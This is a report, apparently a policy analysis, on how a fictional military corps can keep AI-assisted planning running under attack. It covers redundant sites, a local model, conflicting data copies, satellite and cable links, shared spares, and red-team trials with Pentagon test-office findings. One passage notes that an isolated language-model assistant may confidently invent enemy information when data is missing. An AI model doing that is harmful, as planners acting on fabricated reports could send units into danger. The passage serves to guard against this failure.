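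The figures cover a single attack. If a second one comes before any repair, each site's chance of surviving both is 0.64. Ignoring the shared danger, the corps's chances then fall to 0.70 if it needs two sites and 0.95 if it needs one. Iran attacked Bahrain again in July, so planners should expect repeat attacks.

A corps left with one site can usually do less. The surviving site may not have enough computing power for everyone, particularly if other users are moving their work to it at the same time. The corps's staff can then switch systems off in the order the commander has already set.

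### A smaller model close to the users

The language-model assistant is the hardest tool to fit on one small site. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that edge computing processes data on small local servers or in the devices themselves, and that edge AI also runs the models there. Software for this is becoming available. For example, DefenseScoop reports that Anduril's mobile computers can run Palantir's Edge software.

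A local model is a fallback with limited capacity. If 400 users each send the assistant three requests an hour, it receives 20 a minute. If the mobile site can answer only 6 a minute, 70% of the requests have to wait or go unanswered. The corps could reserve the assistant for the 20 or so planners working on the next order, who could then each send about 18 requests an hour.

The devices also have to exchange data without a server. In an ordinary design, two tablets in the same tent may communicate through a distant data centre, and they lose contact if it fails. The US Marine Corps is evaluating software from the company Ditto that lets phones, radios and drones pass data directly to one another, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026). This resembles Baran's mesh. In trials with the Army, Marines have also worked on ways for small units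 to use Maven's data over jammed or low-bandwidth links (U.S. Marine Corps).

It is unclear how far anyone has tested operating without the cloud. Marine documents mention trials with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found few details on whether they cut off the cloud itself. Much of the case for Ditto comes from the company itself.

A language model may also invent facts when data is missing, which is partly why Anthropic has argued against using its models in battle. An assistant cut off from the corps's other sites may have current weather data but no enemy reports, and could still write a confident paragraph about the enemy. The age limits in the dependency table should therefore also apply to the assistant's summaries, so that the software blocks any section whose data has expired.

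### Copies that disagree

Every extra site holds another copy of the data, and the copies stay the same only while the links work.

Suppose a depot has 60,000 litres of fuel and the link between two computing sites breaks. A planner at one site promises 40,000 litres to the armoured brigade, and a planner at the other, who cannot see this, promises 35,000 to the artillery. Each site's records are consistent, but the promises total 75,000 litres. Many systems settle such conflicts by keeping the latest entry, which would delete one unit's fuel from the records without telling the unit.

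A common solution is voting, in which the software accepts a change only if a majority of sites, here two of three, record it. Two groups of sites then cannot accept conflicting changes, but a site on its own cannot accept any. This is one reason software often needs two sites. Letting the planning software run on one site raises its chance of survival from 0.896 to 0.992, but the corps then risks conflicting records.

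The corps can limit that risk by choosing a rule for each kind of data:

- For fuel, each site gets a share in advance. If each may promise at most 30,000 litres while the link is down, the total cannot exceed the stock. The drawback is that one site may run out while the other has fuel to spare.
- For bridges, planners use the lowest load limit in any copy until an engineer has checked.
- For orders, only one named officer may release them, and a deputy takes over only after a set time without contact. Even then, a brigade may receive two orders, so each needs a number that shows which one replaces the other.

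The further apart the copies are, the harder they are to keep identical. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 1 millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart and 50 milliseconds between sites 5,000 kilometres apart. A thousand changes, each waiting for the last, would take at least 1 second at the shorter distance and 50 seconds at the longer. Designers therefore usually let a distant copy lag a few seconds behind, and the changes made in those seconds are lost if the main site is destroyed. A bank may find that unacceptable because it would lose payments. A corps that issues a plan every 6 hours can tolerate the loss for nearly everything except the record of released orders, so it can keep a copy much further away than a bank can.

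Extra sites also need more people. Keeping four guards on duty in 8-hour shifts takes 12 soldiers per site, not counting technicians and fuel deliveries. Each site is also another place where somebody can steal the plan. If an intruder has a 5% chance of getting into any one site, the chance of getting into at least one is 14% with three sites and 26% with six. Reserve sites could hold encrypted copies of the plan, with the keys kept elsewhere, but someone would then have to get the keys to them in an emergency.

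### Viasat and the case for diverse links

A brigade needs a working communication link to use a surviving data centre. Gorman warned that the Middle East has few routes for fibre-optic cable, so damage to them could prevent customers from shifting their work to another region. Kahn counts 17 undersea cables through the Red Sea, which carry most data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

Satellite links avoid the cables but can be attacked through their equipment on the ground. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They entered through a misconfigured remote-access device on the ground, reached the system that manages customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. They did not attack the satellite itself. Viasat's account of March 2022 says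 the attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German company Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems within about five weeks.

The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the Viasat outage, and the British government believed that the Ukrainian military was the main target. The military effect is much less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said in March 2022 that the outage had caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. That September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had taken his remark to mean a larger effect than there was, because Ukrainian forces used the satellite service as a backup and still had their landlines. No public evidence shows that the outage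 decided any battle. If Zhora's later account is right, the outage is an example of diverse links keeping a military connected.

Ukraine then came to depend heavily on another satellite service, SpaceX's Starlink. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it had failed along the whole front. Switching to a better satellite service leaves a force just as dependent on a single supplier.

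The corps should check what its links have in common. Two satellite services may use the same ground station, and two cable companies may rent space in the same trench. Identical modems share any flaw in their software. A voice radio that works directly between the headquarters and a brigade shares almost nothing with the satellite link. This makes it a good last resort, although it is slow and easy to locate. The order should be short enough to send by voice radio. At 100 words a minute, a 300-word order takes 3 minutes to read aloud, and a 12,000-word plan takes 2 hours.

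### Spares when everyone needs them

Power companies have long prepared for losing equipment that takes months or years to replace. Under the US industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program, begun in 2006, each member keeps an agreed number of large transformers. If terrorists destroy a member's substation and the president declares an emergency, the other members must sell that company their spares. Utilities also lend each other crews. About 67,000 workers from the United States and Canada helped restore power after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A newer scheme lends computer specialists after cyber attacks.

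Members settle payment and liability before a disaster, and they know which of their parts are interchangeable. Allied headquarters could do the same for generators, antennas and servers, starting by checking which plugs and voltages are compatible.

Mutual aid depends on most members being unharmed. Suppose ten allied headquarters share three spare generator sets. If each has a 10% chance of needing one in a given month, three are enough 99% of the time. In a major war that chance might rise to 50%, and three would then be enough only 17% of the time. The allies would also be buying from the same manufacturers at the same time.

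AI processors are already scarce in peacetime. The head of one of Amazon's partner companies told Haranas that people do not realise how little computing capacity there is, in a year when Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion. US law lets the Pentagon require American suppliers to fill defence orders first, which may delay an ally's orders. The United States has non-binding agreements with more than a dozen partners to consider each other's urgent orders, but these would be very hard to honour if two armies needed the same shipment.

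Equipment that a corps already owns and stores near its units is the most dependable, even though processors age and batteries decay in storage. Allies could also promise each other computing time instead of hardware, as the US Army did between its own regions when it copied services to Europe. An ally can lend server time for a week, but the borrower needs a working link and has to trust the lender with its plans. The corps can also reduce what it needs by having its staff practise with a model small enough for an older processor, so that they can use whatever an ally has left over.

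## Testing whether the defence works

The fictional corps now has layered checks, alarms, a manual plan and copies of its software at three sites. Each could pass an inspection and the brigade could still miss its crossing, because a checklist inspection shows only whether a control exists. The commander needs to know whether the staff can still produce a usable plan on time while a competent attacker is in the network.

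The Pentagon has confused these two questions before. *FY19 Cybersecurity*, from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes how the department kept deploying shared security equipment on its unclassified network to meet a schedule, although several assessments had found that it did not help against realistic attacks. On a checklist, that equipment would count as progress. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge independently whether military systems work in combat conditions.

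### A three-day trial

The most direct test is to have a red team attack the headquarters while its staff are planning. For the corps, the test might run as follows.

1. The commander decides beforehand what counts as failure. The corps already has a floor for this: orders acknowledged by 06:00, no overloaded bridges, no stale data.
2. The staff plan for three days with no attack. They make mistakes on quiet days too, and without this baseline nobody can tell which errors the attack caused.
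3. The red team gets an aim, such as making the brigade late or sending a tank over a weak bridge, and chooses its own route. It starts with a contractor's account, because stealing one could use up the whole trial. Testers therefore have to check separately how well the corps keeps intruders out.
4. The staff know that an attack will come this month, but not when or how. During the attack they issue a plan every six hours, 12 in all, to an exercise force, so that no real unit moves on a false figure.
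5. Controllers outside the staff keep the true figures for every bridge and depot, and the red team logs the time of each action.
6. The corps fixes the weaknesses, and the red team repeats its attack before trying a new one. DOT&E calls this approach "find-fix-verify".

The two runs need different scenarios of similar difficulty. The staff will have had some practice by the second, which slightly flatters the defence.

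### Five measures

The results below are illustrative.

| Measure | What the controllers record | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the intruder's first action to the first alarm that somebody acts on | – | 45 minutes (median) |
| Time to contain | From that alarm to the intruder's last successful action | – | 25 minutes (median) |
| Plans on time | Plans issued by the deadline, out of 12 | 12 | 11 |
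| Wrong plans accepted | Plans issued with an error that would stop or endanger a unit | 1 | 4 |
| Time to restore | From containment until the tools work again on checked data | – | 9 hours |

The attack had little effect on whether plans were finished on time, but four of the plans, a third of the total, were dangerous. The red team had planted eight false figures. The staff caught five, and each of the other three spoiled a different plan. The fourth dangerous plan contained an ordinary mistake. This count is possible only because the controllers had a list of the true figures.

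The time to detect is easy to get wrong when some intrusions are never found. Suppose the red team broke in six times and the staff found four of the intrusions, after 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. The average of those four times is 30 minutes, but it leaves out the two intrusions that nobody found. Treating their detection times as longer than the other four gives the median of 45 minutes in the table.

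The commander should also read the measures together, because a staff that disconnects everything at the first alarm will contain intruders very quickly but issue few plans. Counts of reported incidents can mislead. In fiscal 2025, Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) treats this as an improvement, because crews with embedded defenders and prepared responses were reporting more of what happened to them.

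### Ten trials without a failure

Suppose the corps runs ten such trials and the staff meet the floor every time. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of ten successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

A headquarters that would fail against one attack in four could therefore still get through ten trials unharmed, with a probability of about 6%.

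| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in ten trials raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

The limit is based on the ten trials rather than the 120 plans because the 12 plans in one trial share a staff, a network and an intruder, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each plan separately would wrongly lower the limit to 2.5%. The calculation also assumes that the red team's attacks resemble the enemy's. If the red team uses the same trick ten times, the corps mainly learns that it can stop that trick.

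No corps can run 299 three-day trials. Simulated contests between software agents can be run thousands of times, but they don't test whether staff would accept a wrong plan. The corps can learn more from each trial by recording times and near misses as well as pass or fail. If detection takes longer with each successive trial, the commander is warned before any plan is late.

### What testers found from 2019 to 2023

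DOT&E's red teams have attacked US military networks during major exercises since fiscal 2003. Its public summaries give trends and a few examples, while the detailed reports are classified. Everything in this part predates NGC2.

In fiscal 2019, DOT&E saw "very few instances" of rapid detection and effective response across nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and more than 60 tests of individual programs. Red teams used stolen credentials to cross networks and take important information at will. Testers rarely saw a unit recover from an attack, partly because most exercises did not let red teams do serious damage.

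Two years later, results had improved in some places. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 reports that red teams had difficulty degrading missions where well-trained people actively defended a network that used zero trust ideas. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reports that 49 assessments that year suggested even partial zero trust helped if experienced defenders supported it. In at least two commands, red teams given access to the headquarters network could get no further.

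These findings don't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the people, because commands with good defenders may also have adopted zero trust sooner. DOT&E stressed the importance of people. It also reported that lower-level organisations relied entirely on protections run by higher levels and did not know when those had failed, a problem that better design at one headquarters would not fix. A corps therefore has reason to list such protections in its dependency table and to switch one off during a trial.

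By fiscal 2023, commands "almost always" did better when testers returned, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year. Most networks had effective defences at the edge, but red teams that got past them still generally succeeded, which harmed the mission.

Improvement on reassessment is good news, but it is expected when testers return to check the faults they reported, and it is weaker evidence of how well the defence would handle an attack nobody has tried. The red teams may also have become easier to beat. DOT&E noted that they had lost many of their most experienced members over several years. Even in 2019, no team could routinely imitate the most advanced state hackers.

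### The March 2026 report

DOT&E's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025. DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems but lacked the data for a full assessment in ten of them. It judged the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mostly because of cyber weaknesses.

Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had been survivable. The rise to 50% may not show progress, because the sample is only 12 systems and the mix of systems changes from year to year. If the true share were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time.

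The entry most relevant to a headquarters is probably the one on the Global Command and Control System – Joint, which gives US commanders their shared picture of forces. Its cyber tests did not take place in fiscal 2025 because the host command was unavailable, and testers rescheduled them for January to June 2026. Meanwhile, the program office put two new versions into use and released two more. Testers did evaluate the system in ordinary use at two Pacific headquarters. An earlier test had slipped by a year because the software was not ready, according to DOT&E's *Global Command & Control System*. One cyber test would not show whether the system is secure at every site, since each command configures it differently and decides when to upgrade.

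The Command Post Computing Environment, the Army's existing command-post software for staffs from battalion to corps, has a better record. An earlier version was effective and survivable, but DOT&E judged it unsuitable because of problems with reliability, training and usability. In fiscal 2024 testers attacked a newer version, which DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* calls survivable when trained Army cyber defence soldiers run it with integrated tools. Testers assessed the software and the soldiers together, so a unit without such soldiers can't rely on that finding.

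The Army ran no tests of this software in fiscal 2025. DOT&E removed it from oversight that July because the required testing was complete, and later work will continue in separate programs. The annual report has no separate entry for NGC2, and a good result for the old software would not apply to NGC2, which has a different data layer and dozens of new applications. But DOT&E's cyber teams have begun planning assessments of the Army's secret-level network in the field with several Pacific units, including I Corps, which is getting NGC2.

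US Cyber Command plans and runs its operations with a set of tools called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. Nobody had tested the architecture as a whole. DOT&E had too little data to give even a preliminary assessment of its effectiveness, or any assessment of whether its missions would survive a cyber attack.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He estimated this would save $300 million a year and said the unnecessary work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

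GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), sent to Congress on 30 June, examines the effects of the cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The officers who assess programs took on more of them, some in unfamiliar fields. The halt of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

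Ninety programs also left the oversight list, though that number overstates the loss of oversight because the Pentagon had cancelled some of them and merged others. The size of the remaining list is unclear because Breaking Defense reports 173 programs in May 2025, before the removals, and DOT&E gives the same number for 30 September.

Officers at the test office told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive systems with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They had just lost most of their colleagues and may not be neutral, but they know which tests they no longer have time to review. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of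 that route. None of this shows that a flawed system has already reached a unit because of the cuts, though a smaller test office would be less likely to notice if one had.

### Speed against independence

The Army is instead testing NGC2 continually while building it. Besides the continuous software scans, Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the Army's trials over the past year and passed its findings directly to the developers, its commander told Axios. Maj. Gen. Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division argued that finishing such a complicated system first and then taking it apart for security scans "would take forever".

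He has a point, because test results for last year's version are of little use for judging software that changes every few weeks. The annual report describes a military system that could deliver encryption keys over the network until an upgrade broke the connections. A test before the upgrade would have missed this. DOT&E accepts much of the argument. It acknowledges that the services' testers cannot keep up with constantly changing software, and it wants to use data from contractors' tests and early use in the field. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to test in repeated rounds and to involve testers and users earlier.

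Code scans look for flaws in software, so they cannot show whether a tired officer will accept a false load limit. Army Cyber Command could test that, but it belongs to the service that wants to field NGC2, and the Army has not published what its assessors attacked, how long they went unnoticed or whether the attacks made any plan worse. Insiders can be blunt, as the 2025 memo on the NGC2 prototype was, but the public learned of that memo from the press.

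Having an independent test office doesn't guarantee that tests happen on time. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, had asked for cyber tests of the Global Command and Control System in two earlier annual reports, and the tests were still delayed.

The Pentagon's rules allow both approaches. They require cyber testing during development for every system, including prototypes and systems already in service, and the Department of War wants the results to support a judgement about the mission. It would make sense for the corps to scan every update and to hold a full trial every year and after any major change to the sign-in service or the data layer. Somebody outside the program should choose the attacks, and the results should go to the commander and to an official who has no stake in the fielding date.

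### Locked Shields and GridEx

Two large exercises show how much the choice of measures matters. In Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs every year, national teams defend the networks of a fictional country against a live red team. Judges score them on keeping services running, stopping attacks, reporting accurately, and handling legal and media questions. All the teams face the same attacks, so the scores allow a fair comparison of skill under pressure. However, the networks are built for the exercise, and no real brigade depends on them for its plans.

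The North American electricity industry's information centre holds an exercise called GridEx every two years. Utilities take part from their own offices, follow their own procedures and respond to a scripted series of cyber and physical attacks. The attacks are simulated. Players receive a message that they have lost a substation, then work out whom to call, who may decide and what to do if the telephones fail. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it cannot measure how long utilities take to detect an attack, because the organisers announce the damage.

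A corps needs to test its defence against a live attacker, as in Locked Shields, and with its real staff and procedures, as in GridEx. It can first run a cheaper tabletop exercise. An afternoon is enough to discover, without using a red team's time, that nobody on the night shift has the authority to quarantine the data layer.

### Signs of a weak test

The most common fault in the record is that exercises limit the harm an attack can do. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E found that exercise leaders seldom let troops experience realistic cyber effects, for fear of disrupting other training, and that this produced "a false sense of confidence". The fear is reasonable. If thousands of soldiers travel to a desert to practise manoeuvre and the red team shuts down the network on the first morning, most of them will learn very little. DOT&E's answer was to give every major exercise a "fight-through objective",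 so that operating under attack becomes part of the training. The corps might set aside 12 hours in the middle of an exercise for this.

Other warning signs are easy to check before believing a result:

- The staff knew the hour of the attack. They will have put their best analysts on that shift.
- Controllers declared the sign-in service "down", and everybody went on using it. The staff never had to find the paper kit.
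- Defenders could switch off whatever they liked, and nobody counted the plans this cost.
- Important systems were off limits. In fiscal 2023, the Pentagon still could not independently test the parts of commercial clouds that suppliers treat as proprietary, according to DOT&E.
- The red team had only a week. DOT&E also runs long operations in which testers look for quiet ways in before an exercise starts.
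- Nobody repeated the attack after the fix.

The last of these affects the device certificates that zero trust checks rely on. DOT&E had found that the Pentagon's system for issuing certificates to machines was not survivable against moderately skilled attackers. The program office then dealt with all but one of the problems, but did not run another operational cyber test on the system before the NSA declared the full deployment decision in April 2025.
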